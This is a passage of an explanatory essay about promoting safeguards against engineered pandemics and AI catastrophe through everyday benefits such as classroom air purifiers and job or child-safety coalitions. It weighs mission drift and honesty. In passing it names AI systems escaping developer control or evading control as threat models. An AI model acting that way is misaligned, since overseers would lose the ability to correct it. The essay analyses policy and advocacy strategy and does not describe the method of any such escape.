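# Pitching protection against AI and biological catastrophe by its everyday benefits: coalition-building, mission drift and honesty

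## What it means to pitch protection against catastrophe by its everyday benefits

Co-benefit framing means arguing for a protective measure mainly by its benefits in ordinary years, when the advocate's main reason for wanting it is a rare catastrophe. Two fears currently drive most of it. One is an engineered pandemic, started by a pathogen that somebody deliberately built or altered. The other is an AI catastrophe, in which advanced systems help kill people on a vast scale or escape human control. When these advocates speak to a school board or a legislator, they often talk instead about fewer colds, safer children and hospitals that hackers cannot shut down.

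Clean indoor air is a simple example of this practice. A portable air purifier pulls a classroom's air through a filter, which catches dust, smoke and the tiny droplets that carry viruses. Clean Air for Classrooms, an American non-profit that helps schools choose and run these machines, opens its website with a promise of "fewer sick days, higher test scores, and healthier kids" for a few dollars per student a year. The front page does not mention pandemics. School superintendents have good reason to listen, because in some American states a school's budget depends on attendance. *Clean Air in Schools* (2026), a research summary from Brown University's Pandemic Center, includes an estimate that better classroom ventilation would bring California's schools $33 million a year in attendance funding, against $4 million in extra energy costs.

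Suppose the visitor making this pitch has the same reasons as Jeff Kaufman. Kaufman works at SecureBio, a non-profit that exists to guard against catastrophic pandemics, where he leads a project to detect biological threats "released by governments or non-state actors". He has also argued that the way to have clean air in an emergency is to sell people clean air for everyday use. This visitor's figures on sick days would be no more or less reliable than anyone else's, but the visitor would have come to guard against a catastrophic pandemic, not to reduce sick days.

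### The terms

An advocate's main reason is the one without which he or she would not work on the measure at all. Kaufman's is the pandemic, while a school nurse's main reason for wanting the same purifier is probably the coughing.

The word "co-benefit" comes from climate policy, where the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses it for the good that a measure with one aim does for another aim (Pathak, 2025, *The Assessment of Co-benefits in IPCCs Sixth Assessment Report*). A city that closes a coal plant to cut carbon emissions also reduces soot for the people living nearby. In protection against catastrophe, a co-benefit is a gain that the measure brings even if the catastrophe never comes, such as the sick days that an air purifier prevents in a year without a pandemic. In AI policy, a law that makes companies test their chatbots for harm to teenagers could leave a regulator with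 the staff and powers to inspect far more dangerous systems later. Which benefit counts as the co-benefit depends on a person's main aim. A school superintendent who wants purifiers to improve attendance would see protection from a pandemic as the co-benefit.

The catastrophic tail is the set of rare outcomes in which millions or billions die or people lose control of AI. The term comes from statistics, where a curve of outcomes from mild to terrible thins out into a tail at the terrible end. A normal flu season lies in the thick part of the curve. The worst version of what Kaufman calls a stealth pandemic lies far out in the tail. In a stealth pandemic, an infection spreads widely long before its carriers show symptoms, as HIV did.

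A resilience measure limits harm after prevention has failed. Clean indoor air, early detection of outbreaks and hardened computer systems are examples, since they help whether or not anyone stops the attacker. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Wojciech Zaremba compares resilience to fire hydrants, but also includes building codes and research on keeping AI models under control, which prevent harm as much as they limit it. Most resilience measures have co-benefits, which is a large part of their political appeal.

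A tail-only measure has little or no everyday use. The standard example is a refuge, a sealed and stocked shelter from which a small group could restart civilisation. Co-benefit framing can't help make the case for such a measure, so an advocate who relies on everyday benefits alone will leave refuges out, however valuable he or she believes they are.

Mission drift is a lasting shift of an organisation's or programme's money, staff or demands away from its founders' or backers' purpose. For example, a fund might start by buying schools both air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps as a defence against pandemics, but report to school districts on test scores. Filters remove fine dust that may affect concentration and the lamps do not, so after a few years the fund might drop the lamps. Everyone involved would have acted sensibly, but the fund would then give less protection against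 a new virus than its backers paid for.

### Why protection against rare catastrophes is hard to fund

Advocates would have little need to cite everyday benefits if the risk of catastrophe were enough to attract funding. Jonathan Wiener's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016) offers an explanation of why it is not. In the familiar tragedy of the commons, people who overuse a shared resource such as a fishery can see the damage and sometimes agree to stop, but they have no such experience of rare catastrophes to learn from. People judge a danger partly by how easily an example comes to mind, and they have no example of an event that has never happened. Wiener calls this the unavailability heuristic. Their concern also fails to grow in step with the number of possible victims, which he calls mass numbing. And the threats that usually keep officials and companies careful, such as lawsuits and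 lost elections, are weaker when the disaster could also destroy the courts and kill the voters. The Arithmetic of Compassion's *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?* (2019) adds that emotion plays a part, because people prepare for what they remember with fear and nobody alive remembers the end of a civilisation.

The first difficulty in raising money for protection against catastrophe is the lack of a track record. The expected yearly benefit of a protective measure against a pandemic is roughly *p* × *r* × *L*, where *p* is the chance of the pandemic in a given year, *r* the share of the harm that the measure would prevent and *L* the total harm. For an engineered pandemic, *L* is enormous and the other two numbers are guesses. A donor who puts *p* at 1 in 100 will value the measure ten times as highly as a donor who puts it at 1 in 1,000 but agrees on the other two numbers, and there is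 no history of engineered pandemics to show which donor is right. A finance committee choosing between purifiers and a new roof can reasonably dismiss such an estimate.

People also don't notice when protection works. If filters in ten thousand schools stopped a new virus in its first month, parents would remember a bad season for colds. No official would get credit, and some people would ask why their school district had spent so much on filters.

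Salience, meaning how high the public ranks an issue among its concerns, also matters. Even a pandemic that everyone has lived through does not stay near the top for long. In March 2021 the US Congress gave schools $122 billion to deal with COVID-19 and its aftermath, but Zeynep Tufekci (2023), in *Why haven’t we made it safer to breathe in classrooms?*, reports that only about 34% of districts said they had spent any of it on better ventilation. According to Clean Air for Classrooms' *Frequently Asked Questions*, many schools that did buy purifiers later unplugged them because they saw them as relics of the pandemic.

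Fading fear explains only some of this. Districts could also spend the federal money on tutors and teachers, which they badly needed. David Carel, who leads the classroom project, held workshops with school staff who had used the purifiers during COVID-19. In Clean Air for Schools' *Accelerating the adoption of air filters in every classroom*, an appeal to donors for the same project, he reports that the main problem was the machines' design, and that teachers turned a device down or off when it did not suit their classroom. Quieter purifiers might have stayed on even as public concern faded.

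Everyday benefits avoid most of these difficulties because researchers can measure them within a school year, whereas no advocate can produce comparable figures for protection against an engineered virus. *The Effect of Air Purifiers in Schools* (Bonan, Granella and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that placed 42 purifiers in randomly chosen classrooms among 95 in five Milan primary schools. Pupils in those rooms missed 17% fewer days, or about 2.1 fewer days each per year, at a cost of roughly €6.90 per absence avoided. The paper estimates that the benefits were at least 9.5 times the costs, without counting any protection against a pandemic.

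Measurement can also weaken the advocate's case. Lau, Bovaird and Nosham (2026), in *The Efficacy of Portable Air Filters in Classrooms on Indoor Air Quality*, ran a larger trial in 317 classrooms across 51 Nebraska elementary schools. The comparison classrooms had purifiers with the filters removed, so they had the fan and noise too. Absences due to illness fell in autumn and spring but hardly at all in winter. Overall attendance and test scores did not improve measurably. The illness result is less reliable than the others because the researchers had to exclude the roughly 40% of students whose records linked them to more than one classroom.

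The evidence for higher test scores is weaker than the evidence for fewer sick days. It relies heavily on one accident. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles, the gas company put filters in nearby schools, and maths scores there rose by 0.20 standard deviations, about as much as they would after a large cut in class size. The Milan trial was too small to detect changes in school marks, but it found no effect on reasoning ability. Bonan and colleagues also describe a trial in Bogotá in which scores rose by only 0.03 standard deviations within four months and showed no gain the next year. Advocates who replace an unprovable claim about pandemics with a testable one about exam results risk being proved wrong.

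### The measure, the argument and the omission

People who argue over this practice often fail to distinguish between a measure that has co-benefits, an argument that mentions those benefits, and an argument that leaves out the speaker's main reason for supporting the measure.

A measure's co-benefits don't depend on why people support it. The Milan purifiers cut absences regardless of what the researchers, teachers or manufacturer thought about engineered viruses. Having a second benefit is no reason to object to a measure, but showing that the benefit exists doesn't settle how advocates should talk about the measure.

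An argument that mentions co-benefits can be open about everything else. Carel's appeal to donors gives education, child development and biosecurity, in that order, as reasons to pay for school purifiers. By biosecurity, Carel means having a defence against both seasonal and new airborne diseases in place before an outbreak. Clean Air for Classrooms likewise ends its mission statement with "collective resilience against pandemics". Readers of either text know that pandemics are part of the case and can decide how much weight to give them.

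Whether an argument leaves out the main reason depends on the speaker's motives as well as the words, so the omission is much harder to spot from outside. The front page that offers fewer sick days and higher test scores would be an example if its author would not be working on school air without the threat of an engineered pandemic. Carel's career does not show that this is true of him. He co-founded Panorama Education, a company that supplies data tools to schools, and helped to run a reading programme in South Africa. He joined Blueprint Biosecurity, a non-profit that works on airborne pandemics, only in 2023, and he does not call an engineered pandemic his main reason in his public statements. He may simply be an education specialist who talks to schools about education. If someone with Kaufman's reasons published the same page, it would be leaving out the main reason.

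Advocates whose main reason is preventing catastrophe are using co-benefit framing whether they lead with fewer sick days and mention pandemics later, or never mention pandemics. Much of the debate over honesty concerns only those who never mention pandemics, while the debates over public support and mission drift concern both groups.

Appealing to an audience's self-interest is also different from pitching protection by its everyday benefits. At a healthcare investors' conference in January 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which works on biological as well as nuclear dangers, held a panel on pandemic preparedness as a business necessity. *The Next Crisis Won't Wait*, NTI's account of the event, starts from the disruption that COVID-19 caused to industries and markets. The pitch concerns the audience's own losses, but a pandemic is still the cause of those losses, so the pitch doesn't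 replace the catastrophe with an everyday benefit.

### The people involved and the questions that divide them

Biosecurity non-profits such as SecureBio and Blueprint Biosecurity develop ways to prevent, detect and block outbreaks, and most of the clean-air argument comes from them or from people who have worked with them. AI safety organisations press governments to regulate the most capable systems, and in the United States some of their supporters also run political committees, which raise and spend money on elections. AI companies' foundations give grants. The OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme, for example, covers issues ranging from engineered pandemics to the effects of AI on young people. Campaigners on children, jobs and civil rights want many of the same laws as the AI safety organisations, but mainly to prevent harm to people such as teenagers and job applicants, and they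 may object to calling that a co-benefit.

The money often comes from people with wide interests. In *ACX Grants Results 2025*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2025) announced $150,000 for Carel's purifiers and remarked that "pure air is an easy sell". The same round funded a cause that is much harder to sell, giving $65,000 to Good Ancestors Australia, which briefs members of parliament on the risk of human extinction from AI.

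The views differ on four questions. One is whether more people support a measure when they hear about sick days or child safety than when they hear about the catastrophe, and whether they keep supporting it when it becomes expensive or a well-funded opponent appears.

The measures people will buy for their everyday benefits may overlap only partly with those that would work in the worst case. In classroom trials in Milan and Nebraska, air purifiers improved attendance most in autumn and spring and least in winter, when flu peaks. Bonan and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was Milan's heavier winter smog or the season's infections. If infections were the cause, purifiers may benefit a school without giving it much protection against a fast-spreading virus.

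The third is drift: whether the money and coalitions that advocates gather around an everyday purpose remain available for protection against catastrophe when the two purposes compete for the same budget or the same clause in a bill. The last is honesty. The superintendent who buys the purifiers to improve attendance may get everything the visitor promised and still feel, on learning why the visitor came, that she should have been told before she signed.

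## The case for leading with everyday benefits

People who lead with everyday benefits mostly do so for a practical reason. Air purifiers and legislation protect people only once they are in use, so these advocates look for whatever will get a purifier into a classroom or a bill through a vote. Jeff Kaufman makes this argument about equipment, and Alex McCoy and John Sherman, who campaign on AI, make a similar one about political power.

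### Why Kaufman thinks stockpiles fall short

Kaufman set out his argument in November 2025. He starts from the fact that people sharing a room breathe in each other's air, including any viruses in it, and mostly accept the illnesses that follow. In a serious outbreak they would want clean air quickly. They could bring in more outside air, catch germs with filters and masks, or inactivate them with glycol vapours or far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that researchers think is safe to use in occupied rooms.

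A government could buy this equipment now and store it. Kaufman thinks a stockpile would help, but he gives five reasons why it would fall short. First, a stockpile creates no steady demand, so manufacturers have no reason to keep large production lines running. When demand for N95 masks, which fit closely and filter out fine particles, shot up in 2020, manufacturers needed many months to increase production. Second, few people would have experience installing the equipment or organising its delivery. Third, the machines would be expensive and badly designed, because manufacturers improve a product by seeing how people use it. They could not have learned from machines in storage, for instance, why teachers switched off their purifiers during COVID-19. Fourth, many people would hesitate to use an unfamiliar device during an emergency. Fifth, because a stockpile is expensive and might never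 be needed, a government would probably buy only enough for the most critical places.

Kaufman proposes putting the equipment into wide use before an outbreak, which he calls peacetime deployment. He tentatively suggests that 10% of rooms might be a significant share. Those rooms would already have protection when an outbreak began. The factories that supplied them would still be running, installers would have had years of practice, the machines would be cheaper and better, and the public would be used to them.

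Kaufman doesn't believe that the threat of a future pandemic will ever persuade people to install air-cleaning equipment in a tenth of all indoor spaces. But airborne diseases kill millions of people every year and keep many more home from school and work. If cleaner air reduces that, schools and employers have a reason to pay for it now. He compares this with drinking water, which cities clean every day, not only during cholera outbreaks. He also tells his readers that his main reason for promoting cleaner air is biosecurity.

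Kaufman wants better figures for selling the idea. He imagines a superintendent whose district loses $50 for each day a student is absent, and asks how soon a purifier would pay for itself. The Milan trial allows a rough estimate. If purifiers prevented 2.1 absences per pupil each year, as they did there, a class of 25 would miss about 52 fewer days and the district would keep about $2,600 a year, which would quickly cover a purifier. In the larger Nebraska trial, however, overall attendance did not measurably improve, so a superintendent relying on that result would expect to recover nothing.

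He expects bigger effects where clean air covers more of a person's week. If kindergartens with clean air had about half the usual absences, he argues, parents could see the difference without advocates having to explain the statistics. His example is Germantown Friends School in Philadelphia, where researchers tried germ-killing lamps in 1937, but he admits that advocates need a more recent one. The fall in absences in Milan was too small for most parents to notice.

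Everyday demand would also sustain only limited factory capacity. If a purifier lasts ten years and a tenth of all rooms have one, replacing worn-out machines takes only enough production each year for 1% of rooms. Even if factories increased production tenfold in an outbreak, they would need a year to equip another tenth. Peacetime use would therefore do more to improve a stockpile than to replace one, which fits Kaufman's view that stockpiles help. The gains in design, installation and public familiarity don't depend on this arithmetic and may be the stronger part of his case. But they would help in an outbreak only if the equipment people buy to prevent colds also cleaned the air fast enough to slow a much worse virus.

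### Extending the argument beyond clean air

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, made a more general version of the argument ten years earlier. In *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity* (2015), he accepts that the strongest reason to prevent such catastrophes is their effect on the people who could live over the next thousands or millions of years, but doubts that this reason moves many people. In one study he cites, people discounted lives saved 20 years from now at 25% a year, and lives saved a century from now at 8% a year. At those rates, one life saved today is worth about 87 lives saved in 20 years, or about 2,200 saved in a century.

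Baum proposes two ways around this. One is to point out that most of these catastrophes could happen soon, so preventing them also protects people alive now. The other is to rely on co-benefits and build precautions into things people already do, which disaster planners call mainstreaming. A coastal town that is already redrawing its plans can allow for storm surges with little extra work. Health departments already respond to outbreaks of every size, so a better laboratory or a faster reporting system is worth having whether or not a pandemic could end civilisation. Baum's point is that they can make these improvements while scientists still disagree about how severe pandemics could be.

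Baum concludes that advocates could reduce a large portion of the total risk, "probably a large majority", without asking anyone to care about the far future. The estimate includes measures people would support because they fear a catastrophe in their own lifetimes, so it doesn't show how much risk advocates could reduce by appealing to everyday benefits alone. He bases it on his survey of the risks and the available measures, and calls for quantitative research to check it.

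Baum also thinks this approach treats people better. He writes that it can be "disrespectful and counterproductive" to expect them to drop everything because some research has concluded that the far future matters more. He thinks it is both courteous and effective for advocates to find out first what the other person cares about.

He named measures that the approach can't deliver, including advanced refuges and a permanent blockade of island countries to keep out disease. He also included giving up a dangerous technology, such as AI, altogether, which he thought might sometimes require so large a sacrifice that only the benefits to the far future could justify it.

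By 2026 many people wanted to hold AI back for much more immediate reasons than catastrophe. *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, describes labour groups, from taxi drivers to Hollywood actors, trying to protect their members' jobs. It also describes child-safety advocates who worry about what chatbots do to teenagers, and residents who oppose data centres near their homes. McCoy and Sherman want people who fear an AI catastrophe to join forces with these groups.

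### Borrowing political power

The case appears most fully in *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), an article in Transformer, a publication that covers AI politics. "Normies" is slang for people outside a subculture. McCoy wrote the article while heading the left-wing coalition at Humans First, a political advocacy group. Leading the Future, a network of political committees with money from venture capitalists and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million. McCoy argues that AI safety can't match the industry's money and influence by being persuasive, and needs to ally itself with "constituencies who can lend their power together". Workers, for example, can strike, customers can leave and voters can remove a legislator.

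The AI safety movement had little power of this kind. In March 2026 a protest in San Francisco called Stop the AI Race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, and some of their signs made sense only to insiders. McCoy expects much larger crowds at protests about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He draws on a rule from community organising that a campaign should centre on the people a problem hurts most, because they will fight hardest. In AI these people include graduates who can't find work and women whose faces appear in sexual deepfakes, and few of them belong to AI safety organisations.

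McCoy denies that this means changing the subject. He says job losses and surveillance are symptoms, and the disease is a small group of investors and executives whom nobody can hold to account. He says of these everyday worries, "These are the things that people are feeling right now." He adds that people who feel them may also believe in Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

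Sherman's approach comes closer to the definition of co-benefit framing. An article by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which warned that superhuman AI would kill everyone, persuaded him to leave television and video production. He now runs the AI Risk Network and a non-profit called GuardRail Now. He says openly that his main reason is extinction, but he thinks advocates "have to take side roads to get to the destination". He pictures a family in Ohio. The father dislikes the new AI policies at his office, and a company is building a data centre behind the local school. The teenage son spends hours with ChatGPT, and the daughter wants to leave college to work in construction. Sherman wants advocates, preferably neighbours, to talk to each of them about the worry they already have.

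The argument depends on a link between everyday harms and the catastrophe. Transformer claims that loss of control is a natural extension of job displacement and the concentration of power. The reasoning is clearest for what researchers call gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence step by step without a machine revolt. Governments and companies have to take notice of ordinary people partly because they need their work, taxes and cooperation. That need shrinks if AI does the work, and if AI also watches everyone, officials can keep order with less consent. On this view, a worker who loses a job to software without having a say in the decision is already seeing a small part of the larger problem.

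The link is weaker for other catastrophes. An AI system could escape its developer's control within a few weeks, or help a terrorist build a virus, even in a country with full employment and strict privacy laws. A union contract that limits automated firing would do nothing to prevent either. A rule that gives outsiders some power over the companies, such as a right to inspect a model before its release, might help in both cases. If McCoy is right that unaccountable companies cause both kinds of harm, a campaign about jobs can end in a law that also reduces the risk of catastrophe. If the causes differ, the campaign may win protections for workers without reducing that risk.

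Transformer also argues that a broad movement would be safer. In April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly written about existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). The article suggests that AI safety advocates sounded the alarm before they had built a movement that could turn fear into political action. This is a conjecture from one case, although decades of climate activism have not produced the violence one might expect if such warnings reliably radicalised people. Sherman's own record complicates this argument. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, parted with him about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. He said he regretted the language and had meant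 that the public would want to shut the work down.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 essay, reaches a similar conclusion from the democratic principle that everyone should have a say in decisions that bind everyone. The essay, posted on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to do the most good through evidence and reasoning), points to a stalled AI bill in London, a slimmed-down AI Act in Brussels and shelved disclosure rules in Washington, and observes that the public was not the organised side in any of these cases. Because this argument is about who should take part as well as what wins, it would still have force if talk of extinction proved as popular as talk about jobs.

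### Agreeing on an action without agreeing on why

Kaufman's purifier serves both purposes by itself, since the same filter catches a cold virus and an engineered one. McCoy's coalition, by contrast, has members with different aims who must agree on a text. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, developed a theory of how such people reach agreement.

Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, asks how judges who disagree about liberty, equality and the purpose of punishment can decide thousands of cases quickly and go on working together. He answers that they often leave the deep questions unresolved. They agree on who wins and on a modest reason for it, and turn to more abstract reasons only if they have to. He calls the result an incompletely theorized agreement.

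One of Sunstein's (1995) examples in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* is a law to protect endangered species. Some supporters believe that people have duties to nature, others want stable ecosystems, and others hope that an obscure plant will yield a medicine. They can all vote for the law. Drivers can likewise accept a 60-mile-an-hour speed limit without any theory of criminal punishment. Sunstein counts this kind of agreement as a source of social stability and a way for people to show each other respect, since nobody has to attack a colleague's deepest beliefs to reach a decision.

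Sunstein distinguishes agreement on particular outcomes from agreement on general principles. People who all favour racial equality, for example, may disagree bitterly about affirmative action. Legislators often tell a new agency to make "reasonable" rules and leave officials to argue over what the word means. Both kinds of agreement are incomplete, but agreement on a particular outcome at least settles what will happen.

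The distinction helps in judging AI coalitions. AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports that the conservative figure Steve Bannon, progressives, labour unions and faith groups signed a joint declaration in March 2026. Its 34 principles are grouped under headings such as keeping humans in charge and avoiding concentration of power. The range of signatories is remarkable, but they are mostly agreeing on general principles. A union may read "keeping humans in charge" as a limit on automated management, while an AI safety researcher may read it as a limit on training systems that nobody can shut down. By contrast, Understanding AI describes the work of Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Mark Warner, who have proposed a law to track the jobs lost to AI. This is a much smaller step, but people can agree to collect the figures even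 if they disagree about what to do with them.

*Bridging the Gap* (2021), by the AI policy researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, applies Sunstein's idea to a split in their field. Some researchers worked on harms that were already happening, such as biased software, while others worked on dangers from far more capable future systems, and each side at times saw the other as a distraction. Stix and Maas propose that the two sides cooperate on selected policy projects that serve both, while each keeps its own view of what matters most. A rule that companies must report serious failures of their AI systems would be a natural candidate, since one researcher might want the reports to find discrimination and another to find early signs that systems are evading control.

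This kind of agreement can quickly settle whether to adopt a particular measure and how to word it. An advocate who fears extinction and a teachers' union that considers it a fantasy can support the same measure without either persuading the other.

The agreement can't settle which aim comes first. If the reporting rule passes and the new office can afford ten investigators, the researchers who wanted to find discrimination will want most of them to look at hiring software, and the others will want them in the AI laboratories. The agreement also gives little guidance on cases nobody foresaw, since people usually extend a rule by asking what it was for, and the two groups would answer differently. Stix and Maas acknowledge weaknesses of this sort. They describe such agreements as brittle, treat them as stopgaps, and warn that their principles can be vague.

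Private reasons for supporting a law can also affect how it works. The Kids Online Safety Act is an American bill on children's use of the internet. According to the online publication Spitfire News, Marsha Blackburn, the bill's Republican co-sponsor, has heavily insinuated that the bill's real purpose is to limit children's access to information about LGBTQ people. Many parents support it for different reasons. If it became law, the officials enforcing it would have to decide what counts as harm to children, and some supporters could find that they had helped to pass a law they opposed.

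Sunstein grants that these agreements have "obvious disadvantages". He makes his case for the courts in detail and only suggests that it may extend to democratic politics. Campaign groups can leave a coalition whenever they like, unlike judges, who have to decide the case in front of them and keep working with the same colleagues.

### Whether the allies will stay

That difference leads to the most obvious objection to McCoy's plan, that allies will leave once they get what they want. *Understanding AI* doubts that the groups hostile to AI can form an effective coalition at all, because they don't always agree on the threat or what to do about it. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI politics, fears that the final law would leave out existential risk.

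Even when everyone acts in good faith, an ally may have reason to leave a coalition, as a simple model shows. Suppose a bill has one clause on child safety and another on catastrophic risk, and a parents' group values them at *c* and *k*. The AI companies offer to drop their opposition if the sponsors delete the clause on catastrophic risk. If the group accepts, the child safety clause passes. If it refuses, the full bill passes with probability *q*, or nothing passes. The group does better by accepting whenever *c* is greater than *q* × (*c* + *k*). If it doesn't value the catastrophic risk clause at all, *k* is zero and it should accept unless the full bill is certain to pass. If it values that clause a quarter as much as the child safety clause, it should hold out once *q* is above 0.8.

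McCoy's first reply is that Congress will legislate on AI one way or another, and the organised constituencies that turn up will shape the result. If the AI safety movement stays out of politics, "its concerns will be left out". Transformer adds that existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI in a 2025 poll by the Seismic Foundation, so it may need a coalition to get into a bill. An ally who leaves after two years may still have helped to pass one. This argument is strong for advocates who would otherwise have no influence, but weaker for those who already have influence with officials and could lose it by joining a coalition.

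Another reply is that some allies' demands will outlast a single law. A union that fears automation will have new reasons for concern each time the models improve, unlike a school district that only wants purifiers and is satisfied once it buys them. If McCoy is right that everyday harms and catastrophe have the same cause, the allies also have their own reason to value the clause on catastrophic risk. In the model, *k* is then greater than zero, and a campaign can raise it by explaining the connection.

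Some potential allies already plan for very powerful AI. Catherine Bracy, in *The Critics are Right*, writes that it "doesn't really matter", at least politically, whether human-level AI is close, because the technology is already reshaping society. Her organisation, TechEquity, leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning groups in California, from labour to privacy rights, and assumes that AI will have profound effects on society and the economy. This is close to what Stix and Maas hoped for, because her side does not ask its partners to share a forecast. But it doesn't show that the coalition would hold out for a clause on catastrophic risk if it could get a deal on workers' rights.

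AI safety organisations have also begun to build lasting ties with other movements. Partners who expect to need each other again have more reason to refuse a deal that leaves one of them out. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, employs an organiser who once worked on labour policy for a US Senate committee. According to his staff biography, *Wes McEnany*, his job is to build partnerships with unions and professional associations on AI safety and job displacement. Humans First grew out of the Center for AI Safety, which gave it an initial loan, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. It launched in March 2026 with separate left and right coalitions. That structure addresses another worry, raised in a reader's comment on Transformer's article on "normies", that a purely left-wing movement would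 not move a right-wing administration.

The safest course, when available, is to choose measures whose everyday benefits can't be separated from their protection against catastrophe. Legislators can strip a clause on catastrophic risk out of a bill as part of a deal, but a filter that stops colds also stops other viruses. Kaufman's purifiers will therefore keep working as long as someone changes the filters, even if Kaufman's allies lose interest in pandemics or never have any. McCoy needs his allies to stay, because people must defend an AI law every time a legislature reopens it or sets the regulator's budget.

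## The case for keeping catastrophe at the centre

Some people who fear the same catastrophes as Kaufman and McCoy think advocates should name the catastrophe first and build their organisations around it. One argument for this is that money, members and laws gathered around an everyday purpose end up serving that purpose rather than preventing catastrophe. A separate argument is that officials take a danger more seriously when someone states it plainly, so an advocate who talks about a milder problem gives up support.

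The worry that coalitions will lose focus is separate from the argument that loud public warnings of extinction work. Anton Leicht shares the worry but thinks such warnings do harm. Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. He thinks the warnings work, and his argument doesn't depend on coalitions drifting.

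### Leicht's case against a popular movement

In 2025 Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky were about to publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on superhuman AI for general readers. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht used the occasion to urge AI safety organisations and their funders to avoid attempts to build a mass following.

He first considers who would join. Complicated arguments about losing control of AI have never caught on as a political platform, so organisers would have to draw on feelings people already have about jobs, the environment, inequality or technology companies. People in movements "commit to vague ideas and specific asks", he writes, and they judge success by the asks. This suits AI safety badly because the useful asks keep changing. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around limits on models that took more than 10^25 arithmetic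 operations to train, would by now have an unworkable demand. A small group of experts can drop such a demand quickly, but if a movement drops it, the thousands of people who marched for it may feel betrayed.

A campaign can change its demands more easily when everyone can see the result it is after. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because the number of deaths shows whether they are still serving their goal. No comparable figure shows whether the risk of extinction is falling, and without one Leicht expects the movement to drift towards the concerns its members arrived with, which he calls movement capture. Legislators could also respond to supporters who want "AI regulation" with a law that does little about loss of control, and still take the credit.

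Leicht also fears that AI safety could lose the support it already has. In 2025, 99 senators voted down a plan to stop US states from making their own AI laws, a form of federal preemption. Leicht thinks the opposition carried weight because senators believed it was genuine. If it came out that a few wealthy funders had paid to create a movement, officials could dismiss all public concern as astroturf, meaning fake grassroots support.

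Most of this is prediction by analogy, and one analogy supports the other side. Leicht cites the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union as a movement whose supporters could not easily move on to another issue. But that campaign won its one demand with supporters who wanted it for many different reasons. He says AI safety has no demand as ambitious, yet MIRI had been calling for a worldwide halt since 2024. A law enforcing a halt would need technical thresholds that would go out of date, but the demand itself would not.

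Leicht objects to a broad movement with a vague purpose, but he is comfortable with everyday causes. This is in some tension with keeping catastrophe at the centre. His alternative is narrow groups that each speak for one constituency, and his model is Encode, a youth organisation that has made progress by working on laws against child sexual abuse material. He sees an advantage in groups that outsiders do not identify as mainly about AI safety, but he doesn't discuss the question of honesty this raises.

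### The astronomer who tweets about zoning

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, a 2026 online forum essay, makes a different argument for focus. It imagines an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth in 2035. She testifies before Congress and founds an institute to deflect it, but she also tweets a great deal about zoning reform. She may be right about zoning, but people will wonder how real the asteroid threat is if she has time for other causes.

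The essay separates "load-bearing politics", which AI safety can't avoid, from "hobby politics". The first kind includes rules on computing power, licences and treaties. The second includes opinions on immigration, the Middle East or housing in San Francisco, and each of these opinions loses the whole movement some credibility with people who disagree.

The main evidence is climate change, which became a partisan issue in America even though campaigners had about as universal a message as anyone could want. The essay gives three reasons. Industries that stood to lose from carbon taxes spent decades and billions presenting climate as a left-wing pet cause. The proposed solutions, such as regulation and international coordination, were also things the left already liked. And activists who took up every other progressive cause confirmed the suspicion that the industries had planted. The essay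 doesn't show how much each contributed. If the first two explain most of the split, a movement that stuck strictly to climate would have become nearly as partisan, and AI companies have plenty of money for a similar campaign.

Some readers disagreed in the comments. One thought the real mistake had been keeping away from the left, because that made it easier for people worried about safety to join the AI companies and help them race. The essay's author replied that much of the left thinks AI doesn't work, so it is an awkward ally for people who think AI may work far too well. Another reader pointed out that many people in AI safety see the supposedly separate causes as symptoms of one failure to coordinate, which is close to McCoy's position. A third said that prospective voters for Reform UK, a right-wing British party, are split almost evenly on climate action, so the lesson from America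 may not apply in Britain.

To one observer, Greta Thunberg seemed to have dropped climate change for other causes, and it was no longer clear what she believed. Richard Stallman, the free software campaigner, posts about many subjects, but the observer still found it clear that he considers climate change a threat to humanity's existence. This suggests that a second cause does less harm when the speaker keeps repeating the first.

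The essay criticises unrelated causes, so applying it to co-benefit framing takes a further step. Someone who sells purifiers as a defence against pandemics isn't taking up an unrelated cause by also promising fewer colds, because the same machine does both jobs. The author even recommends giving "each tribe a native reason to care", which is much of what co-benefit framing does. The essay is relevant to campaigns in which the everyday cause needs its own law. A campaign for limits on automated firing, run by people whose main concern is extinction, looks more like the astronomer's zoning.

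### Four ways a pitch can cause drift

The everyday pitch can also change what an organisation buys, counts and defends, without anyone tweeting about anything.

Buyers choose designs that suit everyday use. Suppose a school district compares two purifiers at the same price. The noisy one cleans all the air in a classroom six times an hour, and the quiet one does so three times. If both prevent about as many colds, the district will buy the quiet one, and the manufacturer may stop making the other. Kaufman's factories and trained installers would then make and install a machine that works half as fast. None of the critics here makes this argument. It is an inference from how people shop, and it has a limit, since a quiet purifier that teachers leave on is better than a powerful one they unplug.

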